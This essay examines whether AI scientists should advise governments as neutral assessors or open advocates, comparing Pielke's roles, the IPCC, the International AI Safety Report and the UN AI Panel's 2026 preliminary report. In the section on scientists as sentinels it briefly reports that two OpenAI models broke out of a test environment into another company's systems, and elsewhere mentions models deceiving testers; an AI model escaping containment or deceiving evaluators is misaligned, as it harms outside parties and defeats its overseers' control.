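# Honest broker or advocate: the roles of AI scientists in international policy

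## The roles scientists can play in policy

Scientists who deal with governments can report what research has found and leave the decision to others, or they can ask for a particular measure. Some AI researchers write assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, which describe the evidence without recommending a policy. Others sign open letters asking for a pause in development or a ban on some systems. A few prominent researchers have done both at different times.

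A minister may see a researcher who reports that AI systems are getting better at writing software as a witness. If the researcher then asks for a licensing law, the minister has reason to wonder whether wanting the law shaped the report, even if it didn't. This suspicion can grow more easily between countries. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Researchers who want international rules therefore have to persuade two rival governments, at least one of which is foreign to them.

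### Pielke's four roles

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Its first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, introduces the roles through the example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, retells the four possible answers in her review of the book for American Scientist (2008). The pure scientist offers some facts about a healthy diet. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor towards one favourite restaurant. The honest broker of policy alternatives describes all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

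Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist in practice, since research grants come with expectations of relevance. The other three roles are common. Science arbiters usually sit on expert committees, such as those of national academies, and take only questions that research can answer. Issue advocates try to narrow the range of choices, often to a single outcome. Honest brokers try to clarify or widen that range, and Pielke compares them to a travel website that lists the available flights. Neither arbiters nor brokers recommend a choice, so they are easy to confuse, but arbiters provide the facts they are asked for, while brokers set out possible courses of action, including some that policymakers had not thought of.

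Two older disagreements lie behind the scheme, one about democracy and one about science. In the view of democracy that Pielke traces to James Madison, interest groups compete and scientists may join in like anyone else. In the view he takes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts serve democracy best by laying out options for the people who decide. On science, Pielke criticizes what he calls the linear model, the belief that agreement on the facts has to come before political agreement and that the facts, once settled, can compel a policy. Pure scientists and science arbiters both work from that belief, while issue advocates and honest brokers reject it and differ over whether to fight for one outcome or set out several.

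### When each role fits

Pielke thinks the linear model works in the rare cases where the people involved share the relevant values and face little uncertainty about what will happen. In his example, fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to live, so information about the storm's path and timing settles the matter, and they need only a science arbiter to provide it. He then imagines the same people deciding whether their community should permit abortion. Research on fetal development may inform them, but no amount of it will resolve their disagreement.

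Pielke argues that when values conflict and outcomes are uncertain, scientists should act as either advocates or honest brokers. A scientist who keeps acting as an arbiter in these disputes encourages everyone to argue about values in scientific terms. He also argues that more research can make such disputes worse by revealing new uncertainties, and that people sometimes reach a workable agreement without new science.

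Jasanoff objected that the line between Pielke's tornado and abortion cases moves as knowledge grows. Burning a lot of carbon was once seen as a private lifestyle choice, but climate research showed that it was a shared danger, closer to the tornado case. Her objection also applies to AI. A researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone sees a tornado case, since almost everybody wants to survive, and may naturally conclude that the facts dictate a response. A colleague who thinks that outcome unlikely sees a dispute over growth, jobs and national power, which people value differently. So scientists may disagree about which role fits before they disagree about any policy. Pielke's two conditions cannot settle this, because one of them is the level of uncertainty, which is what the scientists disagree about.

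Jasanoff also doubted that widening the choice always helps. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission drew a line at 14 days, allowing regulated experiments on human embryos up to that point and none after it. In her view, narrowing the choice this way calmed a conflict over values that might otherwise have paralysed policy. A red line on AI, meaning a capability or use that states agree to forbid outright, would narrow the choice in a similar way.

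### Open and stealth advocacy

Pielke does not object to advocacy itself. In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he writes that issue advocates "have a noble role in any democracy". In a later essay, *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, he calls it a trivial question whether scientists should advocate, and answers it, "Yes, of course they should!" He cares more about why and how they advocate, and with what consequences.

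Pielke objects to stealth issue advocacy, which means promoting a policy while claiming only to report the science. His book's leading example is the quarrel over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, the 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmentalists had painted too dark a picture. *Scientific American* ran a set of attacks on it under a heading in which science "defends itself". As Jonathan Adler recounts in *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, Pielke thought the critics were really defending a political outlook and had used the authority of science to do it. He warns that if people come to believe that scientists' conclusions merely follow from their politics, they will stop listening to those conclusions. Jasanoff was less sure about the example. One of the critics, the environmental scientist John Holdren, had called exposing Lomborg's errors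 a scientific duty, and she thought he might simply have been right to insist on accurate facts.

Honest brokers are much harder to find than advocates. In a later series of posts, also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke argues that one person can rarely serve as an honest broker or an arbiter on a heated issue, because experts disagree about what the science shows, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything a policy decision requires. He would give both roles to committees, preferably official ones with good connections to policymakers. By this argument, a single AI researcher with strong views can either advocate openly or join a committee whose other members can challenge those views.

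### One finding in five versions

In July 2026 the UN Panel wrote that one study had found "the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can accomplish" doubling every four to seven months. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's staff give models software tasks and estimate how long skilled people need for each, mostly by timing them. They define a model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A chart in the Panel's report shows the horizon doubling every 6.6 months on the earlier trend and every 4.6 months since October 2024. Over two years, the length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, but only about 11-fold if it doubled every seven.

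A pure scientist publishes a measurement but will probably not be there to advise a technology minister who wants to know how to interpret it. If the minister's office asks for a copy, the scientist will send one.

The science arbiter waits for a question. Say the minister asks whether a horizon of eight hours means that her department can hand a day's programming to an AI. The arbiter would tell her that it doesn't follow:

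- Eight hours is the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. One of the measure's main authors, in a January 2026 note for METR (2026), warned that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile.
- Horizons vary enormously by field. For computer work that depends on vision, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter.
- The figure for any single model is loose. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.
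- The doubling time is much firmer. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways and never moved it by as much as 10%, though one possible bias remained untested.
- Equal multiples are not equal steps. The statistician William Fithian showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

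And there the arbiter would stop, even if the minister plainly wanted to be told what to do.

An issue advocate asks for a specific policy. One might tell a minister, "In the year you need to pass a law, these tasks will roughly double in length two or three times. I want you to license the largest training runs before that happens, and I am here to argue for it." Another advocate could use the same number to ask for public money to put AI agents into every ministry, and the minister would know that this, too, was advocacy.

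An honest broker would give a policymaker a list of options. She could wait for the next measurements, pay for independent testing, require developers to report their own results, license large training runs, seek a treaty with rival states, or push for faster adoption. For each option, the broker would explain what it might cost, how it would fare if the doubling time stayed near four months or the trend broke, and what remains unknown. The broker would also point out that the choice depends on how much risk the policymaker will accept for how much growth, which is hers to decide. Preparing the list takes people who understand software testing, economics and arms control, which illustrates why Pielke wants a committee to do it.

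The stealth advocate also wants licensing but does not say so. Instead, he says, "The science shows that AI's abilities double every four months. It leaves you no alternative to a licensing law." He omits that the figure comes from one study, applies to certain software tasks, and is the faster end of a range, and he presents his preference as a scientific result. An opponent of licensing can do the same by dwelling on METR's wide error bars and concluding that the science isn't ready for a law, when the real objection is the cost. Pielke saw both tactics in the climate debate.

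A speaker can leave out qualifiers without being a stealth advocate, though. When the Express Tribune carried Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the line under the headline stated that "AI task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, but did not mention software or that the figure came from a single study. That looks like ordinary newspaper compression. Identifying a stealth advocate requires knowing what the speaker wants, which is usually the hard part. It was easy at the launch of the UN Panel's report because the Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the demand himself: "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

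### Who has to believe it

How an audience receives any of these versions depends partly on perceived neutrality, the audience's belief that an expert's statements do not serve a cause. This belief can be mistaken. An audience may see a stealth advocate as neutral for years while doubting the neutrality of a careful scientist whose political views are known.

Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how scientific information reached decision makers in water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and a later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they concluded that information needs three qualities to be influential. Credibility means that the audience trusts it as science. Salience means that it answers a question the audience faces, at a time when the answer is useful. Legitimacy means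 that the audience sees the process behind it as fair and attentive to its concerns.

An assessment that falls far short on one quality can fail despite its other strengths. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, lacked salience. It addressed questions that were of little interest to the governments in the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. Perceived neutrality affects credibility because most people cannot check the science, so they judge it by who took part and whether "interests" seemed to decide the result. Efforts to improve one quality can also damage another. Scientists who work closely with officials learn which questions matter, but outsiders may then suspect that the officials shaped the answers. Cash and colleagues argue that all three qualities have thresholds but do not say where they lie, so their scheme is better at explaining why an assessment failed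 than at predicting whether one will succeed.

They also insist that each audience judges for itself. Three audiences matter for AI scientists, and trust from one may not carry over to another. The public mostly learns about scientists through the news. A scientist's own government can call the scientist in, check the advice with its own experts, and perhaps cut the scientist's funding. A rival government also worries that the scientist speaks for the other side. If an American researcher called for a worldwide pause in AI development, some voters might admire the candour, while officials in Washington might see an obstacle and officials in Beijing might see an attempt to lock in an American lead.

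Outsiders also struggle to judge how a rival government receives scientific findings. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the UN Panel's warnings at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the report as independent, scientific and non-politicised. Both responses were favourable, but they do not show how much weight any Chinese ministry gave to the findings.

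Most people who have considered whether scientists should be honest brokers or advocates take one of four positions. Defenders of neutral assessment want scientists to set out evidence and options without recommending any, because governments that distrust each other may still accept a common set of facts. Defenders of open advocacy think that scientists who see a serious danger should say publicly what they want done about it. Critics of the idea of neutrality, including Jasanoff, hold that collecting and sorting evidence already involves value judgements, which scientists should disclose and others should be able to challenge. Some would give assessment and campaigning to separate bodies, so that people who oppose the campaign will still read the assessment.

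## The case for neutral assessment, and the two AI bodies built on it

Defenders of neutral assessment start from Pielke's point that facts cannot settle a dispute over values. If a government had proof that an AI model could help a beginner shut down a power grid, it would still have to decide whether to restrict the model, because a restriction would also take it away from the engineers who use it to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

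Pielke's frequent co-author Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, took this argument further. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), he argued that many disputes suffer from too much sound science rather than too little. Nature is complicated and each discipline studies a different part of it, so each side can find respectable research to support its position. He called this an "excess of objectivity". An ecologist studying genetically modified crops tends to look for what might go wrong in the surrounding fields, while a plant geneticist tends to look for what the new gene does in the plant. Both can be right, and opposing sides will still cite their findings against each other. Sarewitz wanted people to argue about their conflicting values in politics first, and to bring in science once they had some idea of what they wanted.

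This makes him an awkward ally for anyone planning a large assessment. If research gives both sides evidence to use against each other, a long report may give them more. The best reply is probably that an assessment puts the ecologist and the geneticist on one panel and makes them jointly responsible for one text, so it is harder for either camp to quote only the findings that suit it. The two camps still argue about values, but they argue less about facts.

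Experts also lack a mandate to choose for the public. A computer scientist may know far better than a minister whether a model deceives its testers, but she has no special knowledge of how much unemployment people should accept for a safer world, and voters can't remove her if she gets it wrong. When a reporter asked in July 2026 what commitments the UN Panel would push for, its co-chair Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, answered, "We're not prescribing policy. That goes to the member states," according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

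Avoiding policy recommendations can also make an assessment useful to rival countries. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on a licensing law, but officials in both could use the same measurement of what AI models can do, because using it wouldn't commit them to anything. Ressa said the Panel's report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed no policy.

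The UN Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and most rich governments lack the technical staff to follow the field. An official in such a country who receives ten reports from ten groups has to work out what each group wants before using any of the reports. A single source that everybody trusts would spare her that work. United Nations University (2025) therefore advises bodies that do this kind of assessment to stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while producing findings that policymakers can use directly.

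Whether rival governments will in fact share a set of facts is an empirical question, and climate scientists have been testing it since 1988.

### The climate panel as the model

In that year the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published literature and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the leaders of each working group choose authors from among them. The authors are mostly unpaid. Early-career scientists check facts and compare chapters, according to an IPCC overview. Thousands of other experts comment on the drafts, and review editors make sure the authors deal with the comments.

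Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report before the authors start drafting, and they comment on later drafts. Authors must answer every review comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the answers are public (IPCC, 2024). At the end, governments endorse each part of the report at one of three levels, described in an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, adopt the synthesis report section by section, and accept the long underlying chapters whole, without debating the wording. After that, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor corrections or to bring them into line with the summary.

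*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how governments approve the summary line by line. Delegates, seated alphabetically by country, spend about a week on it, or two if the meeting is online. Edits appear on a screen while authors on a podium defend or reword each sentence. A line passes when nobody asks for the floor. If delegations can't agree, the chair may send them into a huddle at the back of the room, or into a contact group led by two neutral delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If no wording satisfies everyone, dissenters can record their view in a footnote or the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the passage.

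Authors have some power too, since changing the text over their objections would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author of a 2014 report, recalled that delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice until the authors threatened to resign. The two camps reached a deal the next day.

This procedure gives governments a stake in the result. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, could tell delegates at a UN summit that their own governments had "full ownership" of the IPCC report's contents. Rival states can agree on a description of the climate, but they agree much less readily on sentences that bear on who should pay. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both bore on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors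 complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked for the record to show that approval did not mean endorsing every finding.

### What "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" permits

Under the IPCC's principles (1998, since amended), reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. They may therefore estimate how much a carbon tax would cost and how far it would cut emissions, or compare routes to a temperature target that governments have already set, but they may not write that governments should adopt the tax.

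The boundary has moved over the years. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts that one of the IPCC's working groups openly debated policy alternatives during the first cycle, from 1988 to 1990. Developing countries disliked this, partly because scientists from rich countries outnumbered their own, and in 1990 governments moved the bargaining to a separate negotiating committee. The IPCC settled into its role as a purely scientific body only after that.

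Even a chart can seem to prescribe policy. For the IPCC's 2001 report, authors drew a diagram, nicknamed the "burning embers", that used blurred colours to show how serious various impacts would become as temperatures rose. They meant it to help policymakers decide for themselves what counted as dangerous warming. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescription, while others found it far too cautious. When the authors revised the chapter for the next report, an American reviewer called it almost "theological" and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C target. At a later approval session Britain, with Slovenia's support, asked to remove dotted lines from the figure "so as to appear scientifically neutral". Mahony concludes that there is no universally accepted line between assessment and prescription, and that participants have to keep renegotiating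 it. Critics of neutrality emphasise this, while the IPCC's defenders think it is enough that participants have usually managed to agree on a line for the report in hand.

After the 2009–2010 crisis over its work, the IPCC (2011) also issued guidance telling its spokespersons not to express personal views on climate policy when speaking in an official capacity. Authors contacted by journalists should explain that they are speaking as scientists and not for the IPCC. Nobody should appear under an IPCC title in someone else's report. Under the guidance, senior leaders should take the most care, because journalists and the public tend not to notice which of their roles they are speaking in.

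### The Safety Report

The two AI bodies adopted the IPCC's ban on recommendations but not its line-by-line approval. The first, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, where world leaders asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has also co-chaired the UN Panel with Ressa since March 2026.

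A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In all, more than 100 experts contributed. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". Panel members could object to a sentence but could not block it, and no plenary met to approve the text.

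Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views, or those of any contributor or supporting government. These are compatible because the chair's job is to answer for the quality of the synthesis, which is supposed to contain what the research supports even where he would put it more strongly.

Governments are still involved in the report. The 2026 edition lists China among its nominating countries, but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, the British Crown owns the copyright, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. A rival state's government might read these as signs of whose project it is, even with the writers in full control of the text.

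The writers describe what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and which methods exist for managing the risks, but they make no specific policy recommendations. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. For the 2026 edition they covered only risks that arise in the most capable systems, and left topics such as bias and copyright to others, including the UN Panel. They also added scenarios to 2030, in which progress might slow, continue or accelerate sharply.

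In a typical sentence, the report notes that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, while a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. It states this without making a recommendation, so both people who want a law and people who think it is too early for one will find support in it.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel's charter is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. While governments were negotiating it, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 member states, which would have given governments more control and made the Panel more like the IPCC. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) provided for 40 experts serving "in their personal capacity" and an annual report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In the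 next draft (United Nations, 2025), negotiators added that the assessments should be "evidence-based" and the membership geographically balanced. All of this wording remained in the resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

Tony Oweke, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks over the Panel. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the contentious part was the Panel's independence from governments. By his account, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which states could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger say in nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The richer countries mostly got their way, though the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates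 whom states put forward. A negotiator from the other side might describe the talks differently.

Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Governments were also wary of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for AI mandates and shrinking donations. The governments didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. But the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

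The selection began with an open call in autumn 2025, which drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, with no more than two from any country or employer, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over strong American opposition (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The United States and China each have two members, the maximum allowed. The two camps in Oweke's story evidently kept their priorities in the debate on the appointments, where the European Union stressed scientific independence and Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, stressed fair inclusion (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

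Members serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, may add thematic briefs when they see a need, and may not cover military AI. Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. He also notes that governments failed to agree on working methods, so the members have to write their own rules for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts, whereas the IPCC's member states wrote those rules for the IPCC.

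No government approves the text, and the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". States do have some influence over the Panel, because the General Assembly can decide at a 2027 review whether it continues. The Panel's dependence on voluntary contributions may give them more. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* argues that the Panel's independence from industry and states remains unproven.

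| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| How governments affect membership | They nominate authors | They nominate advisers, who do not write the text | They may nominate candidates; the Assembly appoints all 40 |
| How governments affect the text | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment; the writers decide | No formal role |
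| Who has the last word | Governments and authors, by consensus | The chair | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| Pace | Six to seven years a cycle | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Subject | Climate change, its impacts and responses | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

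The AI bodies are fast largely because of what the third row shows. Seven years is too long to wait for an assessment in a field where the main measurements double within months. The drawback is that governments can more easily disown wording they had no hand in. Oweke thinks that a panel completely cut off from governments may produce findings they regard as irrelevant.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

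The Panel's members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. They plan to consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas the IPCC does so before.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI call their analysis "balanced", which they define as a commitment to evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Their treatment of jobs is a successful example. Relative employment fell by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects close to zero. The panel reports both findings, where an advocate would have picked one, and suggests that institutions may account for the difference. It lists the labour market, the environment and the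 misuse of AI to make biological weapons among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. The definition covers how members weigh data but not how they choose subjects, and some critics dispute their choice.

The members also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". Bengio and colleagues use the same term slightly differently in the Safety Report. They warn that waiting can leave society exposed, but also that acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions". The Panel mentions that early decisions would rest on limited science, but it explains the harm from delay more fully than the harm from a bad law. A minister who reads only the Panel's version is therefore encouraged somewhat more to act now.

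It is a little unclear how far the members agree. Their disclaimer refers to a "broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point, while Ressa described the report at the launch as "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer is the safer guide, but Ressa's account of the drafting suggests that 40 people from very different places drifted towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, the members restrained themselves even without delegates in the room.

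### Why the co-chairs recommend nothing

At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations, which they declined to give. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommending policies was not the Panel's role, and that if it did so, "our work would become very politicized" and its ability to provide evidence would suffer. He later said that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had witnessed it had advised the Panel to separate science cleanly from policy.

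The example supports only part of his case. The IPCC's summary doesn't contain recommendations either, but governments still fight over it. That is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, but it also suggests that leaving out recommendations won't by itself keep an assessment out of politics, especially one on a technology in which two rival powers lead.

Both co-chairs said that policy belongs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and others that the General Assembly created in the same resolution. "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva," Ressa told reporters. That overstated what the Dialogue can do, since it meets for up to two days a year and has no power to regulate. Separating assessment from policymaking requires another body that can make policy, and in 2026 such a body barely existed.

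Staying neutral in conversation was also hard. When a Reuters reporter suggested to Bengio that some broader initiative would be necessary because no poorer country could deal with the gap in AI alone, he answered, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

### Sentences close to the line

The written report has similar passages. Some of its advice is conditional. For instance, the economic effects of AI "will remain difficult to measure unless national statistical systems are updated", which identifies what measurement would require but leaves governments to decide whether to do it. Some of the advice is hedged, as in "Rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards could mitigate risks". This is a claim about a possible effect, which evidence can support or undermine.

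Elsewhere the Panel presents proposals as options. After listing several existing venues, it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, states and scientists. An honest broker would use similar wording, though a UN panel is not a fully disinterested judge of UN platforms.

Elsewhere, the members avoid prescribing specific laws by staying vague. "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum," they write, combining binding laws with voluntary codes. But "balanced" described an even-handed reading of data in the opening pages, and here it describes a mixture of policies, which implies that a government that wants no binding law is unbalanced.

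A few sentences have no such cover:

- "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems." This follows an argument that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health. Together they make a case against one policy and for another.
- "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture." Research can show what each kind of rule achieves. Calling one of them the most urgent means ranking harms, which is a value judgement. Ressa herself called this "the strongest directional claim in our report".
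- AI agents are "a step change that demands action". The members then set out what rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to take into account.

These sentences are recommendations, though rather general ones. Unlike a campaign's demands, they name no statute, deadline or government that ought to move first. At the IPCC, a delegate from a government that dislikes regulation would very likely have held up the meeting over any of them, given that an American reviewer once objected to a coloured chart. The UN Panel has no delegates who could weaken its findings or object when its members start to prescribe. The members will have to catch such sentences themselves in the next annual report, which is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

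## The case for campaigning openly, and what AI scientists have asked for

Ressa and Bengio, who in July 2026 declined to recommend any policy, have both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a demand that governments agree on enforceable limits for AI. The reasons scientists give for signing such demands are older than AI. In 1914 the zoologist William Temple Hornaday complained that 90% of American zoologists stuck to their desks and did nothing to defend wildlife (Nelson and Vucetich, 2009, *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*). Conservation biologists and climate scientists have since worked out most of the case for campaigning.

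### Warning people and telling them what to do

The usual example is the American chemist Sherwood Rowland, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. He warned the public and politicians and insisted that they control the chemicals. He asked what use it was to make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true". The chemical industry attacked him, and some colleagues wanted to keep him off ozone assessment panels because of his activism, although the panels sometimes included industry scientists.

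The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* (2020), imagines what would have happened if Rowland and his fellow chemists had published in journals and said nothing else. Fifty years later, doctors see far more cataracts and skin cancer, farmers lose crops and livestock, and a commission finds the old papers when it is too late to act on them. She concludes that scientists must act as sentinels for dangers that "ordinary people have no other way of knowing" about. AI fits this description. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. One was unreleased, so outsiders depended on the company or its staff to learn what it could do.

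Oreskes is stricter about scientists recommending solutions. A sentinel will soon be asked what to do about the problem and will be tempted to answer, even though the solutions are mostly legal, economic or social. She trained as a geologist, so she would give a view on storing carbon underground but not on carbon pricing. By this standard, a computer scientist can warn that models are escaping from their tests, and perhaps explain how to contain them, but should leave treaty design to people who understand treaties. Oreskes doesn't fault Rowland for naming a remedy, presumably because the cause of the damage made the remedy obvious. Campaigners for a ban on the most advanced AI believe they are in Rowland's position. Their opponents think that the danger is less certain and that AI is far more useful than spray cans.

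In *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis*, the political philosopher Fossen (2025) also separates warning people of a problem from demanding a particular response. He borrows John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge. A traveller who has been properly warned and understands the danger may still decide to cross. But Fossen thinks the duty to warn becomes more demanding when the harm would be severe and irreversible and fall on other people. An AI company that ignores a warning puts many others at risk, which is one reason a scientist might go on to demand action from governments.

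### Citizens, silence and time

Nelson and Vucetich reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that good citizens should help work out public policy as well as they can. Scientists are citizens, and unusually well trained in weighing evidence, so they should help too, except on the few occasions when their duty to research outweighs this one. They say a scientist who advocates a policy should lay out the case as a chain of premises, including the value judgements, so that anyone who disagrees can find the premise they reject.

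This argument proves less than it seems to, because Nelson and Vucetich define advocacy to include assessing a policy as well as developing or promoting one. On that definition, an economist who estimates the effects of a carbon tax for the IPCC is already an advocate and has arguably done her duty, so she would need another reason to sign a petition.

One possible reason to campaign openly is that other people are lobbying. Nelson and Vucetich write that scientists who refrain from advocacy usually give "implicit, but powerful, support" to whatever the people with the most political power want. In AI, technology companies have a good deal of that power and use it openly. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and other large firms urged American policymakers not to ban open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If academics who consider some of those models too dangerous to release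 keep quiet, policymakers will hear mostly from the firms. An honest broker could still present a ban as one option and describe its benefits and drawbacks, but she couldn't push for it, even while companies lobbied against it.

The other reason for campaigning openly is that waiting for certainty can take too long. Rowland campaigned before he knew for certain what CFCs would do, because he thought the possible consequences too severe to "sit back and watch this for a while". Nelson and Vucetich add that an uncertain forecast doesn't always make the right policy uncertain. They think it is clear that rich countries should emit less carbon, even though nobody knows exactly how the climate will change. The UN Panel calls the same problem of timing in AI the "evidence dilemma". This argument is strongest for measures that are inexpensive or easy to reverse, such as keeping a record of accidents.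 It is weaker for a long ban, which could cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

Some climate scientists have gone beyond petitions. In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, Capstick, Thierry and colleagues (2022) call on scientists to break the law peacefully, for example by obstructing investment banks or pasting research papers onto government buildings. They argue that civil disobedience is now a last resort because warnings have been ignored for decades, and that scientists who risk arrest show they believe their own findings. They dismiss the honest broker as "conveniently unthreatening to the status quo". For evidence, they cite a worldwide analysis in which civil disobedience improved the chances of campaigns against fossil fuel projects. That analysis covered social movements in general, so it is poor evidence of what scientists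 would add. They also acknowledge that people can protest this way in relative safety only in fairly liberal societies. This seriously limits the approach for anyone who hopes to influence both the US and Chinese governments.

All six authors disclosed that they had participated in and supported groups that carry out civil disobedience over the climate. This openness is an advantage of declared advocacy over stealth advocacy, since readers know what the authors want and can allow for it. The political theorist Thompson (2020), in *The Professional Ethics of Witnessing Professionals*, holds that professionals should report, warn, criticise and even lobby on climate change, but should not neglect their own conflicts of interest. He also warns against bias, oversimplifying, overstating the consensus and claiming authority outside one's field.

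### Büntgen's objection

Openness doesn't remove the worry of Ulf Büntgen, a Cambridge geographer who urged climate scientists in 2024 to keep research and activism apart. According to the student newspaper Varsity, he has "no problem with scholars taking public positions on climate issues", but he thinks they should begin a study without a vested interest in the outcome. He fears that some select the information that suits them or blame too much on human-caused warming. He also complained of activists who "pretend to be scientists", and warned that academics could lose credibility as a result.

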